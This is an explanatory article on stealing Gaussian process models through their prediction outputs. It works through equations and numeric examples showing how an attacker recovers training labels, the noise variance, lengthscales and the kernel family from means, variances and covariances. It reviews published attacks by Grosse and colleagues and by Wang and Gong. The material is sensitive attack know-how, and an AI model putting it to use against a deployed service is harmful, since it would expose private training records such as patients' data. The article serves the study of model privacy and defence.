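# Stealing a Gaussian process model through its predictions: recovering the training data and the hyperparameters

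## Gaussian processes and what an attacker can see

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, used as a prediction model. It takes a set of training examples, each an input paired with a measured value, and predicts the value for any new input, along with how uncertain that prediction is. A standard GP keeps every training example and makes each prediction by comparing the new input with all the stored ones. A neural network instead condenses its training data into weights, so its owner can delete the data after training.

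In model stealing, an attacker reproduces a model by submitting inputs and reading outputs, without seeing its internals (black-box access). A GP's training data are part of the model, so a complete copy includes records that the owner may have promised to keep private. Little research addresses this problem directly. The central study is *Killing four birds with one Gaussian Process* (2021), on GP classifiers, by Grosse, Smith and Backes, who knew of no earlier work on reverse engineering or stealing a GP.

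### How a GP predicts

In *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), the definition is short: a GP is a collection of random variables, and any finite number of them have a joint Gaussian distribution. There is one variable for each possible input x, namely the value f(x) of an unknown function. Two things specify the whole process. The mean function gives the expected value at each input before any data arrive, and most treatments set it to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, so it fixes how much the value in one place tells about the value in another. A common choice is the RBF kernel, which has the shape of a Gaussian curve:

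k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here ℓ is the lengthscale, the distance over which the kernel decays. The function is wiggly when the lengthscale is short and flat when it is long. The signal variance s² sets how far the function typically strays from its mean. The noise variance σ² is the assumed variance of the measurement error in the training values, or labels. The owner either fixes these three hyperparameters or fits them in training, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to the training labels. Some models have many more hyperparameters. Rasmussen and Williams describe a model of a robot arm with 21 input variables and a separate lengthscale for each, which makes 23 hyperparameters with the signal and noise variances.

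All of this describes the prior, the model before it has any data. Training consists of conditioning the prior on the labels. The labels and the function's value at a new input are jointly Gaussian, and the standard formula for conditional Gaussian distributions then gives the posterior at that input, with

posterior mean = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

posterior variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

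where X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels, k(x, X) for the row of kernel values between the new input and each training input, K for the table of kernel values among the training inputs, and I for the identity matrix. The product α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y does not involve x at all. It is a list of weights, one per training input, and the posterior mean is the sum of the kernel values multiplied by those weights.

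For example, suppose a Gaussian process has two training inputs, 0 and 1, with labels 1.593 and 0.113, an RBF kernel with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1, noise variance 0.1 and a zero prior mean. The kernel value between 0 and 1 is exp(−1/2) = 0.607, so K + σ²I has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.607 off it. Solving for the weights gives 2 and −1 after rounding, so the posterior mean is 2k(x, 0) − k(x, 1). At the query x = 0.5, both kernel values are exp(−1/8) = 0.882, and the posterior mean is 2 × 0.882 − 0.882 = 0.882. The subtracted term in the variance is 0.913, so the posterior variance is 1 − 0.913 = 0.087 and the standard deviation is about 0.3.

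The same model's predictions do not match its training labels exactly. At input 0, the posterior mean is 2 − 0.607 = 1.393, while the label is 1.593, because the model treats part of the label as noise. Far from the data, the predictions return to the prior. At x = 5, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, to three decimal places. Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, explains that kernel values are large near many training inputs, so the term subtracted from the prior variance nearly cancels it. As the query moves away, the kernel values shrink, so the mean returns to the prior mean and the variance rises to its prior level.

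How fast that happens depends on the lengthscale. With ℓ = 0.3 and everything else in the example unchanged, the query at 0.5 has a mean of 0.385 and a variance of 0.887, because the two training inputs on either side are now too many lengthscales away to constrain the prediction much.

The hyperparameters can also compensate for one another. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the lengthscale at wrong values and refitted the other hyperparameters. With a lengthscale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 and a wiggly function ran through nearly every point. With a lengthscale of 3, the noise rose to 0.89 and most of the variation was fitted as noise. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true values, but the owner needs the training labels to compute it. An attacker has to use the model's predictions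 to distinguish between such combinations.

### Classification

When the labels are classes, say −1 and +1, a Gaussian cannot describe them directly. The GP instead models a latent (hidden) function that ranges over all real numbers, and a link function maps its value to a probability between 0 and 1. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, treat two such links, the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and the probit, which is the cumulative Gaussian curve. Both map a latent value of 0 to a probability of 0.5, and the logistic maps 2 to 0.88. The posterior over the latent function is then no longer Gaussian, so the exact regression formulas no longer apply. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, applied the Laplace approximation to this problem. It finds the most probable latent values at the training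 inputs and fits a Gaussian around that peak with the same curvature. As in regression, the latent mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, with one weight per training input. The latent variance uses a separate quantity for each training record in place of the single noise variance. Averaging the link function over the remaining uncertainty in the latent value gives the class probability.

Grosse and colleagues used the Laplace approximation because its simplicity allows formal analysis. Other classifiers may well use another method. Nickisch and Rasmussen compared several and, unless computing time is very short, preferred expectation propagation. This method adjusts the Gaussian step by step to match the posterior's means and variances. An attacker who had the right data and hyperparameters but assumed the wrong approximation would still get somewhat different weights.

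### What the service returns

The least informative service returns only a label. For a two-class GP with a symmetric link and a cut-off at 0.5, that label gives the sign of the latent mean but not its size, so each query gives the attacker at most one bit.

A class probability gives the attacker more information than a class label, but it combines the latent mean and the latent variance into one number. With the probit link, the standard formula for the probability is Φ(m / √(1 + v)), where m is the latent mean, v is the latent variance and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A mean of 1 with zero variance and a mean of 2 with a variance of 3 both give 0.841, so the attacker cannot tell them apart from the probability at that input alone, though queries at other inputs may help.

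Regression services usually return the posterior mean, and often the variance too, because uncertainty estimates are a large part of why people choose GPs. The mean depends on the labels, the inputs and the hyperparameters together. The variance in GP regression does not depend on the labels, since y does not appear in its formula. A list of variances therefore gives information about where the training inputs lie, as measured by the kernel. In classification with the Laplace approximation, the variance does depend on the labels, because the quantities that replace the noise variance depend on the fitted latent values, which in turn depend on the labels.

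"Variance" can also mean two things. Some services report the variance of the underlying function, and others report the variance of a new noisy measurement, which is larger by σ². In the running example, these are 0.087 and 0.187 at 0.5, so an attacker who mistakes the second for the first is off by 0.1, which is more than the correct value.

The most informative output is the joint covariance between several queries. For a batch of inputs, the same variance formula gives a matrix with the individual variances on the diagonal and the posterior covariances between pairs of queries elsewhere. In the running example, the posterior covariance between the queries 0.5 and 2 is −0.059, although their prior covariance is 0.325. The negative sign means that if the function is higher than expected between the two training inputs, it is probably lower than expected beyond them. A service that reports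 each query separately does not reveal the off-diagonal entries.

Grosse and colleagues gave their attackers different parts of this list. For membership inference, they compared the predictive mean, the predictive variance, the two together, and the latent mean before the link function. Many commercial interfaces would show less.

### What the attacker knows beforehand

An attacker may know more about a model than its outputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), uses "black box" when the attacker has only the outputs, "white box" when the attacker knows the architecture and parameters, and "grey box" for everything in between. For a GP, it helps to consider separately what the attacker knows about the model, the features and the data.

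An attacker may know nothing about the model, only that it is a GP, or also the kernel family and some or all of the hyperparameters. They may also know how many features an input has, what the features mean and how the owner scaled them. Scaling matters because a lengthscale is a distance between inputs, so an attacker who submits inputs in metres can't use a lengthscale in centimetres without knowing the conversion. It also matters whether the service accepts any input or only plausible ones. The attacker may have no data, similar records from the same population, some of the training records, or all of them mixed with others, without knowing which ones the owner used.

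Grosse and colleagues give the attacker different knowledge and access in each attack. To find the kernel, the attacker knows only that the target is a GP classifier, but may submit artificial inputs such as a vector of all zeros or all ones. To find the lengthscale, the attacker knows that the kernel is RBF and submits unaltered samples. For this attack, the table of attackers in the study's preprint lists the training data as unknown, but the accompanying text allows data knowledge from black box to white box, and the experiments test attackers who know all, half or none of the training data. In membership inference, the attacker starts with a large fraction of the data already marked as members or non-members of the training set, an assumption that is generous to the attacker and that Grosse and colleagues call a worst case.

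### Three attacks and how they fit together

Model reverse engineering infers the kernel or the hyperparameters from a model's outputs, often through specially chosen queries. Membership inference determines whether a record that the attacker already holds was in the training data. It usually exploits the higher confidence that many models have on records they were trained on. Grosse and colleagues point out that a GP need not be overconfident on its training data, which makes the attack harder. The running example supports this, since the posterior variance is 0.0869 at the training input 0 and 0.0873 at 0.5, where there is no training input.

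The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues separates model stealing attacks that recover exact properties of a model, such as its parameters or hyperparameters, from those that only approximate its behaviour, usually by training a substitute model on its outputs. Grosse and colleagues adopt a strict definition for GPs, in which stealing means recovering everything that defines the model, both the parameters learned in training and the training data. The survey lists membership inference as a different kind of attack from model stealing, but for a GP the two overlap because the training data are among the things to steal.

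Grosse and colleagues arrange the attacks by what remains hidden from the attacker:

| | Lengthscale known | Lengthscale unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data known** | White box | Model reverse engineering |
| **Training data unknown** | Membership inference | Model stealing |

In the white-box cell, the attacker has nothing left to infer. In model stealing, both parts are unknown, so Grosse and colleagues treat it as a combination of reverse engineering and membership inference. They tested those two attacks separately but not in combination.

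The scheme is useful, but it simplifies in two places. "Lengthscale" stands for the kernel and all the hyperparameters, although an attacker may know some of these and not others. The lower row also leaves out a limit of membership inference, which only tests whether records the attacker already has were in the training set. It can therefore assemble the training set only if the attacker's candidates include it, which is easy to arrange for scanned digits from a public benchmark but not for strangers' hospital records. An attacker without candidates needs input recovery, the computation of training inputs from the outputs alone, and the scheme has no cell for that.

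### Why owners care

GPs are common in medicine, and Grosse and colleagues give this as a reason to study what the models leak. Their examples include modelling the cost-effectiveness of osteoporosis treatment and monitoring patients through wearable sensors. Nickisch and Rasmussen mention GP classifiers for predicting prostate cancer and diagnosing rheumatic disease. In such models, a training input can be one patient's measurements. Even the fact that someone is in the training data may be sensitive, because if the owner trained the model only on people with a certain disease, membership implies the diagnosis.

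Other owners have money at stake. Collecting and labelling data takes expert work, and so does choosing good hyperparameters. Providers recover the cost by charging for each query, and Oliynyk and colleagues list avoiding fees and daily caps as one motive for stealing a model. Another motive is to prepare a further attack. Someone with a private copy can search it for as long as they like for inputs that the original will misclassify. This is serious when the model filters spam or malware, two of the tasks on which Grosse and colleagues tested their classifiers.

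Language models are already being copied through their outputs on a large scale. Distillation trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, so the copy imitates the original's behaviour but does not recover its parameters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six companies of the same practice. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

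## What a complete copy requires

The prediction algorithm in *Regression* takes the training inputs, the labels, the kernel, the noise variance and a query, and returns the posterior mean and variance. Anyone who has everything except the query can reproduce every prediction. An attacker who has only the training inputs, the kernel and the noise variance can compute the labels from the service's answers.

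### Recovering the labels

The predictive variance does not depend on the labels, so an attacker who knows the kernel, the hyperparameters and the training inputs can compute the variance at any input, and the covariance between any two inputs, without querying the service.

The mean also needs the weights α. At the training inputs themselves, the posterior means are m(X) = Kα. An attacker who queries the service at each training input has n linear equations in n unknowns, where n is the number of training examples, and the solution is

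α = K⁻¹m(X)

With these weights the attacker can compute the mean everywhere else. The labels then come from the definition of the weights, α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, which rearranges to

y = m(X) + σ²α

Each training label equals the model's prediction at that input plus the noise variance times that input's weight. This follows from the standard equations and is not a published attack.

In the running example, the service returns 1.393 at input 0 and 0.213 at input 1. Solving α₁ + 0.607α₂ = 1.393 and 0.607α₁ + α₂ = 0.213 gives weights of 2 and −1 after rounding. The labels are then 1.393 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.593 and 0.213 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.113, so two queries complete the copy. The means at 0.5 and 2, which are 0.882 and −0.336, give the same weights, and in general almost any n distinct queries will do.

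Grosse and colleagues set up equations of this kind and concluded that an attacker cannot solve them for the training inputs, because the equations have one unknown per training point and each input has many features. There is only one weight per training point, so the system does have the right number of unknowns for recovering the weights, and therefore the labels.

Ting derives two common extensions that change the procedure slightly. If the prior mean is not zero, the attacker has to know it and subtract it from the answers before solving for the weights. If each measurement has its own noise variance, as often happens in astronomy, the attacker needs all n variances and multiplies each weight by the variance of the corresponding measurement.

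Rounding is a more serious obstacle. A GP smooths its labels, and undoing the smoothing magnifies any error in the predictions. In the running example, the two labels differ by 1.480 and the two predictions by only 1.180, a loss of about 20%. If the inputs were 0 and 0.1 instead, the difference between the predictions would be less than 5% of the difference between the labels, and the attacker would have to multiply it by 21 to recover the original. Rounding the predictions to three decimals could then shift each recovered label by about 0.01. That may be tolerable for two records, but a large training set can contain many near neighbours, and the errors grow as the inputs get closer together.

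### What each output leaves open

Suppose the service returns only the mean. Each row of the table below describes a GP with training inputs 0 and 1 and lengthscale 1, and the values come from the standard equations. The first row is the running example.

| Signal variance | Noise variance | Labels at 0 and 1 | Mean at 0.5 | Variance at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.593, 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.087 |
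| 1 | 0 | 1.393, 0.213 | 0.882 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.393, −0.787 | 0.882 | 0.402 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.593, 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.175 |

The four models have the same mean at every input, not just at 0.5, so no number of queries to the mean can distinguish them. The model in the second row has no noise, so its mean passes exactly through its labels, which are the true model's predictions. The model in the last row has the correct labels but twice the true value of both variances. This leaves the mean unchanged because it depends on the variances only through their ratio.

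If the attacker knows everything else, a single predictive variance near the data is enough to recover the noise variance, because the predictive variance there rises steadily with the noise variance. At input 0, the predictive variance is 0.087 in the true model and exactly 0 in the noiseless one.

An attacker who only wants the current predictions may not care which row describes the true model, but the difference affects predictions once someone adds data. If the models in the first two rows receive a new record at 0.5 with label 1, the true model's mean at 0.5 rises from 0.882 to 0.937, while the noiseless model's mean rises to 1.

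A training record can also have no effect on the mean. Rearranging the label formula gives each weight as (label − prediction) / σ², so a record whose label the model predicts perfectly has weight zero. If we add a third record to the running example at input 2, with the label −0.336 that the model already predicts there, the weights become 2, −1 and 0. The mean does not change anywhere, but the variance at 2 falls from 0.614 to 0.086. A weight of exactly zero is unlikely with real-valued labels, but small weights are common, and rounding can hide them. The mean therefore reveals most about the records that fit the model worst, such as a patient with an unusual reading.

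Some facts about the training data affect neither output. Suppose the owner measured input 0 twice. In *Regression*, each measurement has its own noise, so the two labels can differ. Both records contribute the same kernel curve to the mean, so the mean depends only on the sum of their weights. Labels of 1.493 and 1.693 give the same predictions as labels of 1.093 and 2.093, because both pairs average 1.593. The two records act as one record with the average label and half the noise variance. An attacker who knows the noise variance can tell from the posterior variance that there were two measurements, but can recover only the average of their labels.

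Whole features can disappear in the same way. The kernel that Williams and Barber use has a separate scale for each feature, and training can make the scale of an irrelevant feature so large that the feature's values in the training records have no effect on any output. Queries then can't recover those values, but a copy doesn't need them.

### Classifiers

For classifiers, the labels are easier to recover, provided that the service returns the latent mean. With a logistic link and the Laplace approximation, the most probable latent values a at the training inputs satisfy

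K⁻¹a = t − π

where t stands for the labels, coded 0 and 1, and π for the fitted probabilities of class 1. Both Williams and Barber and Ting derive this condition. The left side is the vector of weights, so each weight is the record's label minus its fitted probability. A fitted probability always lies strictly between 0 and 1. The weight is therefore positive if the label is 1 and negative if it is 0, and the attacker needs no noise variance to get from weights to labels.

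For example, suppose a Gaussian process classifier has training inputs 0 and 1 with class labels 1 and 0, and an RBF kernel with lengthscale and signal variance 1. The latent mean is 0.179 at the first input and −0.179 at the second, so the fitted probabilities are 0.545 and 0.455. Solving for the weights gives 0.455 and −0.455, and their signs reveal the labels, with positive for class 1 and negative for class 0.

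Here the predicted classes would have given the same answer, but they would not if the owner had mislabelled a record or if a patient's diagnosis differed from that of every similar patient. The model may then predict class 1 at a training input whose label is 0, but the weight there is still negative.

The size of the weights also helps the attacker find the signal variance. In regression, the mean alone does not determine this variance, because doubling it and halving every weight leaves the mean unchanged. In a classifier of this type, each weight must also match the record's label and fitted probability. If the attacker in the example assumed a signal variance of 2, the weights would be 0.228 and −0.228, but a record with label 1 and a fitted probability of 0.545 must have weight 0.455, so the assumption is wrong. With a probit link, the signs of the weights still give the labels, but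 a different formula gives their size.

Once the attacker has the labels, refitting the classifier completes the copy. Ting shows that the Laplace approximation maximises a strictly concave function. This function has a single peak, so the attacker's fit must reach the same latent values as the owner's. This assumes that both use the same link function and approximation, and that the owner chose one set of hyperparameters. Williams and Barber instead averaged the predictions over many sampled sets of hyperparameters, and a copy of such a model would need all the samples.

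Records that the classifier fits confidently are hard to detect because they have little effect on either the mean or the variance. A record with label 1 and a fitted probability of 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01 in the mean. In the variance, 1/(π(1 − π)) takes the place of the noise variance, and it rises from 4 at a fitted probability of 0.5 to about 101 at 0.99. In regression, a well-predicted record may contribute nothing to the mean, but it still lowers the variance as much as any other record at that input would. Swapping the two classes throughout the training set leaves the variance unchanged, so the variance alone can't show which class is which.

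All of this requires access to the latent mean. If the service returns class probabilities, the equations are no longer linear in the weights. If it returns only class labels, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any label, because the latent mean keeps the same sign at every input.

### Sparse Gaussian processes

A sparse GP avoids the cost of storing and comparing all the training data. It summarises what the model has learned at a small number of inducing points, which are inputs Z that the owner picks or that training adjusts. Training produces a Gaussian distribution for the function's values at those points, with mean μ and covariance S. The predictions are

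posterior mean = k(x, Z)K_Z⁻¹μ

posterior variance = k(x, x) − k(x, Z)K_Z⁻¹k(Z, x) + k(x, Z)K_Z⁻¹SK_Z⁻¹k(Z, x)

where K_Z is the table of kernel values among the inducing points. The subtracted term is the reduction in variance that would follow if the model knew the function exactly at the inducing points, and the last term adds back the uncertainty that remains there. The formulas follow from Ting's equations for the Laplace approximation, with the inducing points in place of the training inputs and μ and S in place of the fitted latent values and their covariance.

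An attacker can reproduce every prediction of the underlying function from the kernel with its lengthscale and signal variance, the inducing points, μ and S. The attacker doesn't need the training inputs or their labels, and needs the noise variance only if the service adds it to the reported variance.

A model with one inducing point shows how much of the data such a copy can lack. In the running example, with the inducing point at 0.5 and the standard approximation for regression, training gives a mean of 0.909 and a variance of 0.060 at that point, and the posterior mean everywhere is 0.909 × k(x, 0.5). Both training inputs are equally far from 0.5, so the labels affect the result only through their sum, 1.706. Two labels of 0.853 each would produce the same model. With more inducing points, the predictions depend on more weighted sums of the labels, but many different sets of labels still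 lead to the same predictions if there are fewer inducing points than training records.

Grosse and colleagues tested a sparse GP classifier because it does not store the training data directly, and membership inference mostly became harder. But some sparse methods choose a subset of the training inputs as inducing points, so not every sparse GP is private. Rasmussen and Williams used a method of this type for the robot arm model in *Regression*, with a subset of 4,096 of the 44,484 training cases. A thief who recovered those inducing points would have the inputs of about 9% of the training cases.

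### Copying the model, its behaviour or its data

An exact copy of a GP has the same internal parts as the original. For a standard GP, these are the kernel, the hyperparameters, the training inputs and the labels, which Grosse and colleagues require for model stealing. For a sparse GP, the inducing points and their distribution replace the training data.

A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer as the original to every query, even if its parts differ. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that extracting a model's exact parameters guarantees identical behaviour, but identical behaviour does not guarantee identical parameters. If a service returns only means, all four models in the table above agree with it perfectly, although three have the wrong noise variance and two have the wrong labels. If the service also returns variances, only the true model is equivalent. Oliynyk and colleagues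 measure how well a copy imitates a model by its fidelity, the share of predictions on which the two agree. A copy can therefore have perfect fidelity and still be wrong in any part that does not affect the predictions being compared.

An attacker who steals the owner's training data still needs the hyperparameters to copy the model, because the same data give different predictions with a different lengthscale. An attacker who computes every training input correctly may still not know what the numbers mean. Grosse and colleagues note in their preprint that recovered data are useful only if the attacker knows the features. A recovered image is recognisable at once, but for a malware detector the attacker still has to find out which property of a program each number describes.

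## Recovering the kernel and its hyperparameters

Computing the labels requires the kernel and its hyperparameters. An attacker who lacks them can learn several by querying far from the training data, where predictions depend only on the prior. The noise variance usually affects only predictions near the data, and the attacker needs training records to interpret those.

### Queries far from the data

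A kernel is stationary if its value depends only on the difference between the two inputs. The RBF kernel is stationary and decays to zero with distance, so a query far from the data returns the prior mean and the signal variance. A periodic kernel is also stationary but doesn't decay, so querying far from the data doesn't work on it. The calculations in this subsection follow from the standard equations and are not published attacks.

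Four lengthscales from the nearest record is usually far enough, because an RBF kernel with signal variance 1 has fallen to 0.0003 at that distance. An attacker who doesn't know the lengthscale can move outwards until the predictions stop changing. Some owners subtract the average label before training and add it back to each prediction, in which case a distant query returns the average label of the training set.

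Class probabilities are less useful for recovering the signal variance because, far from the data, a two-class GP with a zero prior mean and a symmetric link returns 0.5 whatever the variance is. The attacker also needs the service to accept distant inputs, which may be impossible if every feature is a pixel brightness or a yes-or-no answer.

If the service returns joint covariances, two distant queries also give the lengthscale. Their posterior covariance is just the kernel value between them, so for an RBF kernel, a signal variance s², a gap g and a covariance c give

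ℓ = g / √(2 ln(s²/c))

If the signal variance is 1 and two inputs that are 1 apart have a covariance of 0.607, the lengthscale is 1. The gap between the inputs should be roughly the size of the lengthscale. With a lengthscale of 1, a gap of 0.01 gives a covariance of 0.99995, which a service that rounds to three decimals reports as 1, and a gap of 5 gives a covariance of almost zero. If each feature has its own lengthscale, the attacker starts from one distant input and shifts one feature at a time. For the robot arm model with 21 input variables, a single batch of 22 queries could be enough, one for the starting input and one for each shifted variable.

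Another distant query tests the kernel family. At a gap of 1, the RBF kernel in the example and an exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′| / 2ℓ²) with ℓ = 1, both equal 0.607. At a gap of 2, the RBF kernel falls to 0.135 and the exponential kernel to 0.368.

The noise variance can be recovered from queries far from the data only if the service includes it in the variances it reports. In the running example, each of these queries then has a reported variance of 1.1. Noise doesn't affect the covariance between two separate queries, so two queries that are far from the data but very close to each other still have a covariance of almost 1. Subtracting that covariance from 1.1 gives the noise variance, about 0.1.

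Few services return joint covariances, but some reveal them indirectly. *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling* (2026) analyses the release of whole functions sampled from the posterior, and derives bounds on what they reveal about the training data. The attacker in that analysis sees neither the mean nor the covariance, but the sampled functions reveal information about both. They can also reveal the hyperparameters. Far from the data, a sampled function behaves like a draw from the prior. Over a long enough stretch, its average squared value approaches the signal variance, and the average product of its values at points one unit apart approaches the kernel value at a gap of 1.

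An attacker who sees only separate posterior means can still estimate the lengthscale from how fast they fade. Beyond the outermost training record, that record comes to dominate the weighted sum, so the mean follows a single Gaussian curve. The logarithm of such a curve is a parabola, and its curvature depends on the lengthscale but not on the record's position or weight. Three means m₁, m₂ and m₃ at equal spacing h therefore give

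ℓ² ≈ h² / (2 ln|m₂| − ln|m₁| − ln|m₃|)

In the running example, the means at 4, 5 and 6 are −0.0104, −0.000328 and −0.0000037, and the formula gives a lengthscale of 0.99, against a true value of 1. If the means are rounded to three decimals, the last two become 0. The attacker then has to use the means at 2, 3 and 4, where both records still matter, and gets 0.87.

### When the attacker knows the training data

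An attacker who has the training data and lacks only the lengthscale can compute the prediction for any trial lengthscale and look for one that matches the service's answer. This means solving an equation in one variable. In the running example, the service returns a mean of 0.882 at input 0.5, which matches lengthscales of both 1 and 0.57. A second query at input 2 distinguishes them, since they predict −0.336 and −0.036 there.

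Grosse and colleagues narrowed their claims between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, they claimed that solving a linear system yields a single lengthscale from two queries, or one lengthscale per feature from d + 1 queries, where d is the number of features. They made a similar claim about computing the training data. The system is not linear, because the lengthscale appears inside exponentials and a matrix inverse. In the published version, they allow an analytic computation only if the model has one global lengthscale and the attacker knows everything else. An attacker who is willing to solve the equations numerically does not need conditions this strict, as work on a closely related model helps to show.

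Kernel ridge regression is a prediction method that picks weights α to minimise

|y − Kα|² + λαᵀKα

The first term measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The second penalises wiggly functions, and the regularisation constant λ sets the balance between them. The minimum is at α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, which is the formula for a GP's weights with λ in place of the noise variance. The two methods therefore make the same predictions, except that kernel ridge regression doesn't provide a variance. If the kernel has no signal variance of its own, λ corresponds to the noise variance divided by the signal variance.

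Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to recover λ from the training data and the weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which for an invertible K gives

λα = y − Kα

Each record supplies one equation, and λ is the only unknown. Wang and Gong solve the system by least squares, which gives λ = αᵀ(y − Kα) / αᵀα. In the running example, the weights are 2 and −1, and the differences between the labels and the predictions, y − Kα, are 0.2 and −0.1. This gives λ = (0.4 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.1, the correct noise variance.

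Wang and Gong proved that the attack returns λ exactly if the weights are an exact minimum. If the weights are slightly off, the error in λ is proportional to the deviation. They tested the attack on three regression data sets, from 442 diabetes records with 10 features to 19,937 indoor-location records with 529, and on seven values of λ between 0.001 and 1,000. The relative error was below 10⁻⁴ for all the regression algorithms. It was smallest for ridge regression and kernel ridge regression, which have closed-form solutions and therefore reach the exact minimum. If the owner of a large GP solves for the weights only approximately, the weights are less precise, and so is the attacker's estimate of λ.

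The attacker in this study is a customer of a machine learning platform who uploads training data and wants to know the λ that the platform chose. Knowing λ saves the customer money because choosing hyperparameters takes many rounds of training. On Amazon Machine Learning, Wang and Gong had the platform train a logistic regression on 3% of their training data, recovered λ, and paid for a single training run on all the data with λ already set. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02, and the accuracy was within 1% of the full-price model's.

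Amazon did not disclose the model's weights, so Wang and Gong first recovered them from 200 queries with an existing equation-solving attack. In separate tests on the diabetes data, estimates of λ remained accurate for the regression algorithms when the weights were stolen this way. For a GP with a known kernel, the corresponding step is to compute α = K⁻¹m(X).

Wang and Gong also tested whether rounding the weights protects λ. Rounding to one decimal raised the error in λ by a factor of 10¹¹ for ordinary ridge regression on the diabetes data, though the error was almost zero before rounding. For LASSO, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, the factor was only 100, and the error stayed below about 10⁻³ on every data set. Wang and Gong attribute the difference to the penalty, since a squared penalty like ridge regression's makes the error in λ inversely proportional to the size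 of the weights, which are often small. Rounding to one decimal changed the models' test performance by less than 2%.

A GP service is more likely to round its predictions than its weights. If it rounds the two means in the running example to 1.4 and 0.2, the attacker computes weights of 2.02 and −1.03, and a noise variance of 0.093 instead of 0.1. Records that lie close together would magnify the error, as they do for the labels.

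For their Gaussian kernel, Wang and Gong fixed the width at 10 and assumed that the attacker knows it. But n records give n equations for the single unknown λ, and in general these agree only if the kernel is right. The attacker can use the surplus to find the lengthscale as well, an extension that follows from the same equations and is not a published attack. In the running example, suppose the attacker knows both records and the means there, 1.393 and 0.213, and tries several lengthscales:

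| Trial lengthscale | Noise variance implied by the record at 0 | Noise variance implied by the record at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.022 |

Only the true lengthscale makes the two records agree. The attacker gets both the lengthscale and the noise variance from two answers, although the analysis by Grosse and colleagues rules this out. The trials assume a signal variance of 1. Without that assumption, the mean gives only the ratio of the noise variance to the signal variance, and the attacker must also query the variance far from the training data to separate the two.

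The same method recovers the signal variance of a classifier. Wang and Gong attacked kernel logistic regression, whose weights satisfy 2λα = t − π. This is the earlier condition for the weights of a GP classifier, apart from the factor 2λ. Matching the two conditions gives a signal variance of 1/(2λ) if the logistic regression uses a kernel with signal variance 1. In the earlier classification example, λ is 0.5 and the signal variance is 1. Wang and Gong report accurate estimates for their classifiers too, though less accurate than for ridge regression because training stops slightly short of the exact minimum.

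### Finding the lengthscale with part of the data, or none

Grosse and colleagues tested attackers who had only half the training data or none. Their targets were GP classifiers with an RBF kernel, trained on eight two-class tasks from six data sets. For each task they tried lengthscales up to 151 and chose a short and a long one that gave similar accuracy. The table gives each lengthscale with the classifier's test accuracy in brackets.

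| Task | Training points | Short lengthscale | Long lengthscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files (Hidost) | 500 | 0.5 (98.4%) | 1.9 (99.6%) |
| Android malware (Drebin) | 750 | 0.5 (94%) | 1.9 (94.8%) |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 (91.7%) | 5 (90.2%) |
| Forged banknotes (Bank) | 500 | 0.3 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| Handwritten digits 9 and 1 (MNIST) | 500 | 1 (98.3%) | 8 (99.5%) |
| Handwritten digits 3 and 8 (MNIST) | 500 | 1 (93.4%) | 8 (97.1%) |
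| House-number digits 9 and 1 (SVHN) | 1,500 | 8 (88.5%) | 16 (87.6%) |
| House-number digits 1 and 0 (SVHN) | 1,500 | 8 (88.7%) | 16 (88.7%) |

The attack relies on GP training being deterministic, so that two GPs with the same data and hyperparameters give the same outputs. The attacker trains GPs with different lengthscales and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the target's. Grosse and colleagues trained 50 classifiers for each target, with lengthscales from half to about one and a half times the true value, in steps of one fiftieth of that value. They measured the absolute difference between each classifier's outputs and the target's on test data that neither had seen. The attacker's classifiers used the target's training data, entirely different data from the same task, or an equal mixture of the two. The attack needs few queries because the attacker can compare every trial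 model with the same set of outputs from the target.

With the same training data, the difference shrank as the lengthscale approached its true value, and the attack worked. In the preprint, Grosse and colleagues mention only small irregularities, for SVHN and Bank at the long lengthscale.

When half the data was shared and the true lengthscale was long, the outputs were generally closest at a lengthscale near the true one. For Drebin, however, the difference was smallest at the top of the range, and for SVHN and Spam it hardly changed with the lengthscale. When the true lengthscale was short, the minimum was near the true value for Bank and for the digits 9 and 1, but at the bottom of the range for SVHN and the malware data. If the minimum is at the edge of the range, the attacker can conclude only that the search should have covered a wider range.

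With entirely different data and a long lengthscale, the difference fell slightly as the candidate value approached the true one, and its minimum was on average at a value somewhat above the true one. At short lengthscales, the curves were flat for every task except the two MNIST ones, where the minimum was again at too high a value.

Grosse and colleagues give a few of the estimates. For long lengthscales, the attack returned 17.28 instead of 16 on SVHN and 2.16 instead of 2 on Bank. For short lengthscales, it returned about 1.04 instead of 1 on the digits 9 and 1. They call the other short-lengthscale estimates inaccurate or impossible to determine. In the preprint, however, they described all the short-lengthscale estimates as accurate except those for malware and SVHN, where the attack returned 4.48 instead of 8.

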